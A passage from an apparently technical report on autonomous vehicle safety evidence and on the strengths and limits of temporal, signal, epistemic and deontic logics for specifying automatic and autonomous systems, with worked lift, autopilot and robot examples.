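This is the smallest distance that could be enough. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before its rate could be estimated to within 20%. Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers is also estimated to take billions of miles, though *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate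 when crashes are few. The basic argument is older than driverless cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points to two predecessors in aerospace from almost 25 years before the RAND report.

In 2016 the distance looked out of reach, since Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Google's project, now called Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is within 4 million miles of the threshold. The fleet drives millions of miles a week.

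Reaching 275 million miles does not complete the proof. The calculation assumes no deaths, and *Data* reports one, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then hit by another vehicle. If that death counts, the threshold rises to 435 million miles. The figure of 1.09 also covers all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive mainly on surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths.

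The evidence on more common kinds of crash is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo argues that its cars could not have such a record if they could not handle most of the challenging situations that human drivers meet. That is a good argument, but the record also depends on the cars' chosen domain and the remote staff they can contact in uncommon situations.

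A fleet of cars can have a low crash rate even if there are many situations it would handle badly. Suppose there are 1,000 such situations, and each occurs on average once in 10 billion miles. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about 27 of them. If engineers fixed all 27, the fleet would still meet new ones almost as often as before, because about 973 would remain. For this reason, Harel and Marron (2021), in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, consider distance driven an inadequate measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour its makers have tested. A car may meet fewer new situations in a million miles on familiar streets than in an hour at a street festival.

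The record of 271.3 million miles also combines many past versions of the software, and a new version could behave differently on its first day. The record applies even less to a new city, where the mix of situations is different.

### When "obstacle ahead" is enough

A designer could object that most unforeseen situations are new only in their details. A vehicle that stops for any solid object will stop for a sofa in the yard, even if nobody at the factory imagined one there. On this view, the team needs only a modest number of broad categories to cover most of the millions of combinations.

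Engineers already rely on this idea in testing. Sifakis and Harel describe grouping scenarios that satisfy the same properties, so that testing one covers the rest of its group. For example, three cars following one another along a lane pose much the same problem whatever their make, as long as their speeds and distances are similar.

Marron and colleagues call an object, event or state unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or cannot match it to that representation while running. A sofa is therefore not unexpected for a vehicle that has the category "obstacle" and can tell that the sofa belongs to it. Defining categories by properties helps, because the vehicle can then classify an object without knowing what it is. For example, it can classify a sofa as an obstacle because its laser scanner measures a solid shape a metre high.

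Matching can fail by missing an object that is there or detecting one that isn't. The delivery vehicle's cameras miss the contact lens, and Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

Even correctly matching an object to a category helps only if the same response suits everything in that category. Marron and colleagues give the example of defining dangerous species by their properties, as any living thing that has big eyes or big teeth or can crawl. This definition includes an unfamiliar snake but also a human baby. On the road, braking hard is right for a concrete block but may be wrong for an empty plastic bag when a lorry is close behind. The categories "water" and "person" also include no information about the risk of splashing someone.

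The objection therefore holds best for avoiding collisions at low speed, where stopping is nearly always acceptable and it hardly matters what the object is. It is weaker when the vehicle has to understand the situation. Harel and Marron list police instructions, poorly marked diversions and passengers' medical emergencies among the things that people handle routinely but autonomous vehicles do not yet handle adequately. If a police officer stands in a junction waving cars through, a vehicle that treats her only as an obstacle will stop and wait for her to move. It will not hit her, but it will block the junction she is trying to clear.

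## Why does temporal logic suit automatic systems?

The designers of a lift know every button and sensor it has, so they can decide in advance how it should respond to each one. It never has to interpret a police officer's hand signals, for example. Engineers can specify such a system in temporal logic, a formal language for stating which sequences of events are acceptable. Amir Pnueli introduced it as a specification language in 1977 and later won the Turing Award for this work, as Nenzi (2024) notes in *Automata and Temporal Logic*.

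### Always, eventually and until

The basic version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a single line of steps. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each step regardless of whether other propositions are true. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives "traffic light is green" as an example. "The light is green or red" is not atomic, because it combines two statements.

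A trace records which propositions are true at each step. Here is an invented one for a lift, seen from the third floor:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call: someone presses the button | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| moving: the car is moving | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| open: the doors are open | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

LTL formulas describe traces that never end, so suppose that nothing changes after step 5. Formulas can use the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), plus four operators that refer to time:

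| Formula | True at a step if | Example from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| ○p (next) | p is true at the following step | ○moving is true at step 1 |
| ◇p (eventually) | p is true at that step or a later one | ◇open is true at steps 0 to 4 |
| □p (always) | p is true at that step and at every later one | □¬call is true from step 2 onwards |
| p U q (until) | q is true then or later, and p is true at every step before that | moving U open is true at step 2 |

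A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Two plain requirements for the lift can now be translated:

- "The doors are never open while the car is moving" becomes □¬(moving ∧ open).
- "Whenever someone calls the lift, the doors eventually open" becomes □(call → ◇open).

The trace satisfies both formulas. The □ at the start of the second formula is easy to forget, but without it the formula would apply only to step 0, when nobody pressed the button, and the lift would pass even if it ignored every later call. Achieve goals in KAOS, written C ⇒ ◇T, mean the same as the second formula because the double arrow already includes "always".

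Operators can also be combined. □◇p means that p keeps happening, however long the system runs, such as when a household robot has to visit the living room again and again. ◇□p means that p becomes true at some point and stays true, such as when the robot goes to the living room and remains there. Control engineers often need the second pattern because they want a temperature or a speed to reach its target and stay there.

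### Safety and liveness

The requirement about moving with open doors is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. If a lift violates it, a finite part of the trace is enough to show the violation, and nothing the lift does later can undo it. The requirement about answering calls is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can violate it, because the doors could still open at the next step.

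Without a deadline, the property would allow a passenger to wait an hour for the elevator. Engineers therefore usually add one, which changes the type of property. Nenzi classifies "the elevator will arrive within 30 seconds of being called" as a safety property, since anyone can tell after 30 seconds whether the elevator has met it. "Safety" is a technical term here, as an elevator that arrives after 31 seconds violates the property without endangering anyone.

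LTL can express deadlines only by counting steps. If q has to follow p after two or three steps, the formula is □(p → (○○q ∨ ○○○q)), and a deadline of 30 seconds at 100 steps per second would need thousands of ○ operators. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) shortens the formula to □(p → ◇[2,3] q), where the brackets give the earliest and latest times for q to follow p.

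### Signals, time bounds and robustness

A thermostat deals with a continuously changing temperature. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic, or STL, for such cases. It adds comparisons between measured values and constants, such as x < 6, and it measures time continuously instead of in steps. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković use the example of a signal x whose size must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, the size of x must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

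□(|x| < 6) ∧ □(trigger rises → ◇[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1))

A yes-or-no verdict on a temporal logic formula doesn't show how close the result was. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) compares two signals that both satisfy the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other barely rises above 10, and a little random noise makes it fail.

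They therefore replace true and false with a number called the robustness value. It is positive if the trace passes and negative if it fails, and its size is the margin. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

- A comparison x > c has the value x − c, and x < c has the value c − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

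Suppose a factory vehicle must satisfy "the distance to the nearest person always exceeds 2 m", and its recorded distances are 4.1, 3.3, 2.6 and 2.9 m. Subtracting 2 from each gives 2.1, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Because the formula uses "always", its robustness is the smallest of these, 0.6. If the smallest distance had been 1.7 m, the robustness would have been −0.3.

Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal satisfies a formula with a given robustness value, any signal that differs from it by less than that value also satisfies the formula. In the example, the margin is 0.6 m, so a sensor error of at most half a metre could not have made a violation look like this pass. The margin can also rule out violations between readings. If the readings are 0.1 seconds apart and the distance cannot change faster than 3 m per second, it can change by at most 0.3 m between readings. That is less than the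 margin, so the distance stayed above 2 m throughout.

The number is harder to interpret when a formula mixes units. If a vehicle meets its distance limit with 0.6 metres to spare and its speed limit with 0.5 metres per second to spare, the rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 0.5, even though metres and metres per second can't be compared directly.

### Specifying a step response

Control engineers often test a controller by suddenly changing the target and watching how the system follows, which they call its response to a step input. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, specify such a response in temporal logic. ROSACE is an open-source benchmark that models the autopilot of a medium-range airliner cruising at 10,000 metres. In one test, the autopilot receives a command to go from level flight to a climb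 of 2.5 metres per second. Three of its requirements are below, with v for the rate of climb. (In the model itself, upward speeds are negative, so the signs are reversed.)

| Requirement | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Settling time | Within 10 seconds, v comes within 5% of the target and stays there | ◇[0,10] □(2.375 ≤ v ≤ 2.625) |
| Overshoot | v never exceeds the target by more than 10% | □(v ≤ 2.75) |
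| Rise time | Once v has reached 10% of the target, it reaches 90% within 6 seconds | □(v ≥ 0.25 → ◇[0,6] v ≥ 2.25) |

The formulas can be checked by hand on a short invented trace:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (metres per second) | 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.45 | 2.5 |

From 8 seconds onwards, every value is between 2.375 and 2.625, so the trace meets the settling-time requirement. Its robustness for that requirement is 0.075, because from 10 seconds onwards v stays at least that far from both limits. The highest value is 2.7, which is 0.05 below the overshoot limit. The rise takes at most four seconds. The trace therefore meets all three requirements, with the narrowest margin on overshoot. If the peak had been 2.8, the aircraft would still have settled in time, but it would have exceeded the overshoot limit by 0.05.

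Even this simple translation required choosing a value from which to measure the tolerances. Control engineers traditionally use the value at which the output settles, which nobody knows until the test is over. Bozzano and colleagues use the commanded target, so a program can check the formulas while the test is running.

The length of the recording also matters, because Bartocci and colleagues count "always" as true on a finite trace if nothing breaks it before the recording ends. If the recording above had stopped at 10 seconds, one good reading at the end would have satisfied the settling-time formula, even if v was still swinging. A test has to run well past the deadline to show that the aircraft has settled.

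### Why this works for automatic systems

The designers could write these formulas because they could list the autopilot's few inputs: a commanded climb rate, a commanded airspeed and the readings of a few sensors. The quantities in the formulas come from that list, and the factory vehicle's designers had no equivalent.

The designers also know the right response to each input. When the command changes to 2.5, the climb rate should approach 2.5 quickly and without much overshoot, whatever the flight is for. A formula such as □(call → ◇open) has an input from the fixed list on the left of the arrow and the known response on the right.

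Disturbances are limited in a similar way. Allgöwer and colleagues observe that engineers can usually describe the physics of traditional car controllers with equations, and can often represent sensor errors as probability distributions. Bozzano and colleagues could therefore test the autopilot against two kinds of sensor fault, random noise and a reading that drifts towards zero, at several levels of severity.

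Finally, a trace contains everything needed to judge whether the system behaved correctly. A specification for a traditional controller refers to only a few physical quantities, and two engineers given the same trace and formula must reach the same verdict. They don't need to know the autopilot's goal or assess whether its decision was reasonable. Allgöwer and colleagues conclude that formally specifying such controllers in STL is generally possible, though often not straightforward.

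### Model checking

Once engineers have a formula, a program called a model checker can check it against every trace that a model of the system can produce. The program either confirms that all the traces satisfy the formula or returns a counterexample, which is a trace that does not.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a junction with two traffic lights, each either red or green. Suppose both start red and each can change colour independently of the other. One requirement is that they are never green at the same time, □¬(g₁ ∧ g₂). A model checker would find a two-step counterexample in which the first light turns green and then the second does. Another requirement is that the first light keeps turning green, □◇g₁. Its counterexample is a loop in which the second light changes back and forth forever while the first stays red. Both counterexamples are possible because the lights are not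 coordinated.

To search all traces at once, the program negates the formula and turns the result into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the traces that break the requirement. It then looks for a trace that the model can produce and the automaton accepts. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so long formulas can take a lot of computation to check.

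Four states are easy to search, but a temperature or a climb rate has infinitely many possible values. Fainekos and Pappas note that for most systems of this kind the model-checking problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. Engineers can simplify the model until it has finitely many states, but the answer then applies to the simplified model. Bartocci and colleagues consider complete verification impossible for cyber-physical systems, because nobody has an exact model of the physical world. For instance, the A320's braking rules would have passed verification if the model had included the designers' false assumption about the shock absorbers.

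### Monitoring

Monitoring is narrower in scope. A monitor is a program that checks one trace against a formula, so it needs no model and works equally well for simple and complicated systems. However, it cannot show whether unrecorded traces satisfy the formula.

During design, the traces come from simulations. Bozzano and colleagues combined the two methods. They used a model checker to search a simplified model of the aircraft for test scenarios covering every combination of faults on their list. They then ran these scenarios in the full simulation and checked the results with monitors their software had generated from the formulas. With normal sensor noise, the autopilot met all its requirements. With ten times the noise power, it no longer settled properly, and with a hundred times, it also overshot. When they gave it three copies of each sensor and a voting rule, one faulty copy in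 each group no longer caused any violation.

The rise-time requirement held at every noise level because the noise made the climb rate swing so much that it crossed the 90% line early. The formula and its result were both correct, but no engineer would consider this a good response. The other formulas showed the problem, which is why a controller needs several.

Monitors can also run while the real system is operating, to warn a person or trigger a correction, but they can then use only what has happened so far. If the climb rate is outside its band at 11 seconds, a monitor can immediately report that the aircraft has violated the settling-time formula. It can never confirm the formula during the flight, because the rate might leave the band later. For □(call → ◇open), which has no deadline, a monitor could neither confirm the formula nor report a violation.

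In *Specification*, Rozier recommends using the same formulas to check an early design and later to monitor the finished system. Both uses have precedents in aerospace. Rozier and colleagues applied model checking to a design for automated air traffic control, and monitors generated by NASA's Copilot software have flown on an Edge 540 aircraft.

### Difficulties with writing the formulas

Preparation took most of the time in the air traffic project. People spent over 100 hours preparing the model and the formulas, while the model checking took less than 10 hours of computing. A later study of a more complex version needed over 1,000 hours of preparation for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each.

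Some of this time goes into checking that a formula means what its author intended. For example, the formula □(call → ◇open) is true of a lift whose call button is disconnected, because "call" never becomes true. Engineers call such a result vacuous. Rozier describes tools that look for vacuous results and tools that check whether a set of formulas contradicts itself.

Step-response formulas have the same weakness to a greater degree, because they apply only when the input contains a step. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026), in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, generated test inputs for a small drone and a light aircraft. At most 1% of the gradually changing inputs for the drone contained a usable step, compared with 10% to 17% of those for the aircraft. Testers use gradual inputs more often, partly because sudden jumps strain motors and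 other moving parts. The standard formulas would therefore return a meaningless verdict for most such tests.

Allgöwer and colleagues write that step inputs are rare or nonexistent in real applications, yet engineers still judge a system with the ideal step response in mind. If an input looks roughly like a step, they expect the output to look roughly like the ideal curve. They would accept one that is a little slower or wavier, but reject one that flattens out in an odd place, since the system may have entered a state that nobody expected. They are comparing whole curves, which is hard to capture with limits on individual values. One approach is to define a distance between curves, but engineers then have to work out what a distance of, say, 0.3 means for their machine.

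Mandrioli and colleagues instead extend STL with statements about frequencies. A slow controller filters out rapid changes in its input, and one that overshoots amplifies some of them, whether or not the input contains a step. Their versions of the rise-time, settling-time and overshoot requirements applied to at least 99% of the test inputs. But engineers have to choose additional settings, such as the length of the time window for measuring frequencies. The experiments used 4 seconds for the drone and 15 for the aircraft.

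### Use in industry

Temporal logic suits automatic systems better than industrial practice suggests. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Specification Formalisms for Modern Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the summary of a seminar with 37 participants from universities and companies, describes formal specifications as rare in industry. Engineers relied on their own sense of correct behaviour, on simulation plots and sometimes on old scripts. Written requirements were typically summaries of discussions with customers. Allgöwer and colleagues say that formal requirements are common in aerospace, but that they usually cover only the software and not the physical process it controls.

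Newer evidence is patchy. Companies use some formal languages for software. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer, 2024) covers ten years of industrial use of TLA+, a language for designing systems and verifying them by model checking. For cyber-physical systems, however, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) still describes people writing requirements in ordinary language and then translating them into formulas by hand, which takes considerable skill in formal methods.

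## Where does temporal logic fall short for autonomous systems?

Designers of a lift or an autopilot know which inputs they must specify responses to, because the set of buttons or commands is fixed. In the requirements section of their 2019 position paper, Allgöwer and colleagues argue that autonomous systems lack this starting point. Formal languages such as temporal logic began as a way to describe the behaviour engineers expected in specific use cases, and they are aimed at automatic and adaptive systems and groups of these. An autonomous system decides for itself how to reach its objective, so it is hard to specify how it should behave in every situation. In *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016) similarly argue that engineers who use temporal logic have to enumerate a system's behaviours and their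 contexts, which takes deep knowledge and a lot of modelling.

Allgöwer and colleagues say that temporal logic is difficult to apply to autonomous systems, not that it cannot describe them, and their argument covers only its use for prescribing behaviour. Engineers can also use it to state goals. For example, ◇(at building C) means that the system must eventually reach building C, but it prescribes no route. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe a robot that has to keep surveying the rooms of a building, recharge between rounds, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. Engineers can express all of these requirements precisely in temporal logic and leave the route to a planner.

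### Events that no proposition records

Tumova and colleagues give their robot eight propositions: meeting room, closet, office, kitchen, lab, epoxy, wifi and charger. If the robot knocks over a vase in the kitchen, its trace is the same as if it had not, so any formula over these propositions is either true of both runs or false of both.

The puddle causes the same problem for the factory delivery vehicle. Suppose its designers chose the propositions "moving", "person within five metres" and "at building C". On one run the vehicle creeps through the puddle, and on another it speeds through and soaks two workers. If both runs produce the same trace, the designers cannot write a formula that allows the first and forbids the second.

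Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give an exact test for this. They start from complete traces, which record every state of the robot, every action and every sensor reading. A task T is the set of complete traces that count as success. Let c be a function that removes some of the information, for example everything except the robot's position. The task can be posed in terms of what remains only if

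c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

In words, no failed run may look like a successful one after the removal. "Reach building C without splashing anyone" fails this test with the three propositions above.

What the propositions refer to matters as well as how many there are. In one of the paper's examples, a robot starts in one of two places and has to find out which. Its light sensor reports "light" or "indeterminate" in a well-lit cell, and "dark" or "indeterminate" elsewhere. One definite reading, either "light" or "dark", tells the robot where it started. Two runs can pass through the same positions with a definite reading in only one of them, so no formula about positions can express the task. With propositions about sensor readings, the task is ◇(light ∨ dark).

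Temporal logic sets no limit on what propositions can describe. Tumova and colleagues mention "there is a cup on the table" and "the robot is at a safe distance from a human". The language can therefore express the missing requirement as □¬splash, once a proposition "splash" is added. But this helps only if somebody thinks of splashing and the engineers have a way to detect it, and in an unforeseen situation nobody has thought of what to add.

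### One broken assumption makes the formula true

Engineers often specify an autonomous system with the formula □A → □G, which means that if the environment always satisfies assumption A, the system always satisfies guarantee G. An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so if A fails at even one step, the whole formula is true whatever the system does.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a factory with four regions: Assembly, Aisle, Walkway and Loading. A robot has to get from Assembly to Loading without being in the same region as an obstacle. Its only route goes through Aisle. The obstacle starts in Walkway, and the user assumes it will stay there, but it moves to Aisle before the robot sets off. The table below continues the example to a collision.

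| Step | Robot | Obstacle | A: obstacle is in Walkway | G: robot and obstacle are apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assembly | Walkway | true | true |
| 1 | Assembly | Aisle | false | true |
| 2 | Aisle | Aisle | false | false |
| 3 | Loading | Aisle | false | true |

Step 1 makes □A false, so □A → □G is true and the run passes. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show the problem as a payoff table. A run scores 0 if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and 1 otherwise, so the run with the collision scores 1, the same as a perfect delivery.

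A computer searching for a way to satisfy a temporal logic formula may find a solution that nobody wanted. In *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015), a robot has to reach a room through doors that it does not control, so the specification needs an assumption about the doors opening. The robot can satisfy the formula by blocking a door so that it can't open, because the assumption is then false and the formula no longer requires the robot to reach the room.

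The best reply is that the designers chose a bad formula and can choose another. Not every alternative helps:

- □(A → G) requires the guarantee only at steps where the assumption holds. The run still passes, because A is false when the collision happens.
- G W ¬A requires the guarantee until the assumption fails. The run passes again.
- □(¬A → ○stopped) requires the robot to be stationary one step after any step at which the obstacle is out of place. The run fails, because the robot drives into Aisle at step 2.
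- □G requires the guarantee unconditionally. The run fails.

Designers can therefore use temporal logic to specify what should happen after an assumption breaks, provided they anticipated the break. Repairing a specification after an unanticipated break is a separate problem. Dropping the assumption altogether, as in □G, may require something no robot can deliver, even though it looks like the safest choice.

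### Walls that might move

A synthesis program computes a strategy from a specification by treating the task as a game between the system and its environment. At each step, the environment sets the propositions that the system does not control, such as those describing an obstacle's position, and the system responds with an action. The specification is realizable if at least one strategy produces only traces that satisfy the formula, whichever permitted moves the environment makes.

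This is much more demanding than asking whether any good trace exists. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) illustrates the difference with a patrolling robot. If two parts of its workspace are not connected, the robot can never patrol both, and the specification is unsatisfiable. If a door connects them, a successful patrol is possible, but the specification is unrealizable because the environment can close the door.

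Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. It is in the middle of a corridor of three cells, and at each step it can stay where it is or move one cell left or right. For each cell i, the proposition wallᵢ is true if there is a wall in that cell. The environment controls these propositions. The designers forget to write that walls don't move, and the program can't infer this from the name "wall". The environment may therefore make all three propositions true at once, so the robot hits a wall whichever action it takes. "Never hit a wall" is then unrealizable, and the program returns no strategy, even though the actual warehouse is safe.

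Adding the assumption □(wallᵢ ↔ ○wallᵢ) for every cell keeps each wall where it was. The specification is then realizable if the robot's cell has no wall at the start, since the robot can at least stay still. Engineers can also build this assumption into their choice of propositions. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) represents walls as fixed regions of the floor, but it treats whether a door is open as information from an environment that the robot does not control.

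Pallets and people move, so the designers have to assume something between "nothing moves" and "anything can appear anywhere". *Spectra Example* specifies a robot that has to evade a moving obstacle. It assumes that the obstacle moves at most one cell in each dimension and then waits two turns before moving again. These limits give the robot time to get away, but a forklift driver in a hurry might break them.

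Whether a specification is realizable also depends on what the machine can do. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's factory, the specification becomes unrealizable once the obstacle can move from Walkway to Aisle, because the robot's only route goes through Aisle. Giving the robot a second route, through Walkway, makes the specification realizable again.

Synthesis can also require too much computation. Meng and Kress-Gazit use a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1), in which each assumption or guarantee is a condition that must either always hold or keep recurring. The time needed grows with the square of the number of states. This is low by the standards of synthesis, but 20 independent propositions give about a million states, whose square is a trillion. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* found realistic models of its robot and doors too large for the tools of 2015, so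 it splits the problem into local ones.

One way to handle moving walls is to replace certainty with probability. Tumova and colleagues describe probabilistic versions of temporal logic for robots with imprecise sensors or motors. If a designer required the chance of hitting a wall to stay below one in a million, a wall that might move would add a tiny risk instead of ruling out every strategy. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and there is no data on how often unforeseen events occur.

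### When every option breaks a rule

A worker steps out in front of a delivery vehicle, too close for it to brake in time. The vehicle's rules require it to always stay more than 0.3 metres from people and always stay inside a painted line. It can either drive straight on and hit the worker or swerve across the line. The temporal logic formula that combines the two rules is false either way, so it gives the vehicle no reason to swerve.

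Robustness values seem to solve this, because they measure how badly a run fails. Here are the values for the two options, with invented distances:

| Option | Distance rule | Line rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 (touches the worker) | 0.2 (stays 0.2 m inside) | −0.3 |
| Swerve | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 (passes 1 m away) | −0.5 (crosses by 0.5 m) | −0.5 |

The combined robustness is the smaller of the two values, and higher is better, so driving into the worker gets the better score. Both rules use metres, so mixed units don't cause this. The calculation treats a 0.3-metre violation of one rule as less serious than a 0.5-metre violation of the other because it gives people no priority over paint.

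Designers can add this information. Tumova and colleagues mention a weighted version of STL in which some parts of a formula matter more than others, and Morse and colleagues rank versions of a specification by strength. Any such ranking has to be added to the true/false verdict.

A formula about one trace also cannot compare options. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to take the shortest route to a cell. One trace shows whether the robot arrived, but checking whether it could have arrived sooner requires comparing that trace with the other possible ones. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, and ordinary LTL and STL cannot express it. The rule "choose the least bad option available" also requires comparing possible traces.

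### What driving needs besides time

On a city street, even the single requirement never to collide needs a long specification. Allgöwer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the precondition, which describes the situations in which a vehicle can guarantee that it will avoid a crash. The precondition has to cover how other road users behave, what the traffic rules are, what happens where they are incomplete, how reliable the sensors are, and how the road is laid out. The position paper lists five components that a specification language for this purpose would need at a minimum. The examples are invented and describe a pedestrian crossing with a van parked beside it.

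| Component | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | How behaviour should develop over time | The car stops before the line and sets off after the pedestrian has crossed |
| Spatial | Where objects are, how they relate to one another, and the shape of the road | The van hides the left half of the crossing |
| Epistemic | Knowledge about other agents and their intentions | The car does not know whether the cyclist means to stop |
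| Predictive | What objects may do next, given what they have done so far | A pedestrian walking towards the kerb may step out within a second |
| Fault models | The sensor errors under which the guarantee still holds | The camera may miss a person for up to three frames in a row |

Temporal logic directly provides only the first, but engineers can often put the rest into the propositions. For example, STL can compare distances, so "stay two metres from the obstacle" needs no special spatial logic. Allgöwer and colleagues accept that most of the components can already be modelled. They see the challenge as combining them in one framework that people can still read, and in 2019 they knew of none mature enough for industrial use. They considered fault models for learned perception an open problem even in isolation.

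### Knowledge and ability

Epistemic logic adds an operator K for knowledge. K p is true if p holds in every state that is possible given what the system has observed. Sakçak and colleagues describe how to compute this set of possible states. After each action, the program finds every state the system could have reached from the old set, then discards those that do not fit the new sensor reading.

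At the crossing with the parked van, the set might contain one state with nobody behind the van and another with a child there. The camera image fits both, so the car doesn't know that the crossing is clear. The rule □(¬K clear → slow) therefore requires it to slow down. A rule about the facts, □(child behind van → slow), wouldn't help, because the car can't tell when to apply it. Designers could instead write □(van beside crossing → slow) in plain temporal logic, but only because they have already worked out that vans can hide children.

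Requirements can also combine knowledge and time. Sakçak and colleagues discuss a robot that works out its position from landmarks. It may have to find its position and then never lose track of it, ◇□K(position), or only find it again from time to time, □◇K(position), where K(position) means that the robot knows where it is. LTL remains adequate in this example as long as its propositions can refer to what the robot knows.

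Ability is harder to express, because a trace does not record what else could have happened. According to Sogokon and colleagues, LTL cannot express "it is always possible for the robot to reach D". A robot that could go to D but never does can produce the same trace as one that is locked out. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes a tree of possible futures instead of a single line. In CTL the requirement is AG EF(robot at D), meaning that from every state the robot can reach, at least one possible future leads to D.

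Whether a possible future happens may depend on luck or on other people's choices. Strategic logics can express what agents can ensure regardless of what others do. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□¬fail means that agents 1 and 2 can cooperate to ensure that the system never fails. Two delivery vehicles that meet in an aisle may be able to guarantee this together, even if neither can do so when the other drives straight at it. Realizability is also a claim about ability, since a specification is realizable if the system can ensure it against any permitted environment. Strategic logic lets designers include such a claim in a requirement, for example that the vehicle must always be able to stop safely.

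### Obligation

Rules such as "do not cut in recklessly" concern what a car ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for reasoning about such rules. They distinguish four statements:

- The car will eventually change lanes. It might do so by skidding.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes, so the change results from its own choice.
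- The car can change lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

The temporal operator □ ("always") can't be used to mean "ought", because □p implies p. If □(stay in lane) meant "the car ought to stay in its lane", it would follow that the car does stay in its lane, and likewise that every other obligation is fulfilled. We also couldn't work out what a car should do after breaking a rule, because "□p and not p" is a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

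Engineers can avoid this paradox by using temporal logic only to judge traces. They can then treat □(stay in lane) as a test, and a trace that fails it contains a violation. But the formula does not help a car that has left its lane decide what to do next. Nothing the car does later can make the formula true, so returning promptly and continuing towards oncoming traffic count equally as violations.

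Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version by the philosopher John Horty called dominance act utilitarianism. It starts from a tree of possible futures, each scored by how good it is. An action rules out some of these futures. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that p is true if every optimal action guarantees p.

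The main example is a car stuck behind a slower one on a two-lane road. It can stay in its lane, or move into the opposite lane to pass and risk a head-on collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the futures in which it stays are worth 5, those in which it passes and returns to its lane are worth 3, and those in which it remains in the opposite lane are worth 0. Staying is the only optimal action, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it pulls out anyway, the futures worth 5 are no longer possible. Returning to its lane is now optimal, so the car ought to do that. This new obligation follows from the same model, without a separate rule for cars that have already violated the first one.

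Designers still have to foresee situations under this approach. The second obligation follows only because they included the opposite lane in the tree and decided how bad it would be to stay there. They no longer have to write a rule for each violation, but they must supply the possible futures and their values.

### What the deontic analysis found in a set of driving rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their approach on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. Its rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas listed six rules and translated four. They left out "be careful of areas with limited visibility" and the duty to avoid an accident if that can be done without causing another, because both were too vague to formalise.

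The first rule is "do not hit someone from behind". The direct translation is that the car ought to see to it that it hits nobody from behind. But a collision may become unavoidable through no fault of the car, and then no controller could fulfil the obligation. The improved version is that the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing such a collision. In this logic, an agent does something deliberately only if it could have done otherwise, so the obligation no longer requires the impossible.

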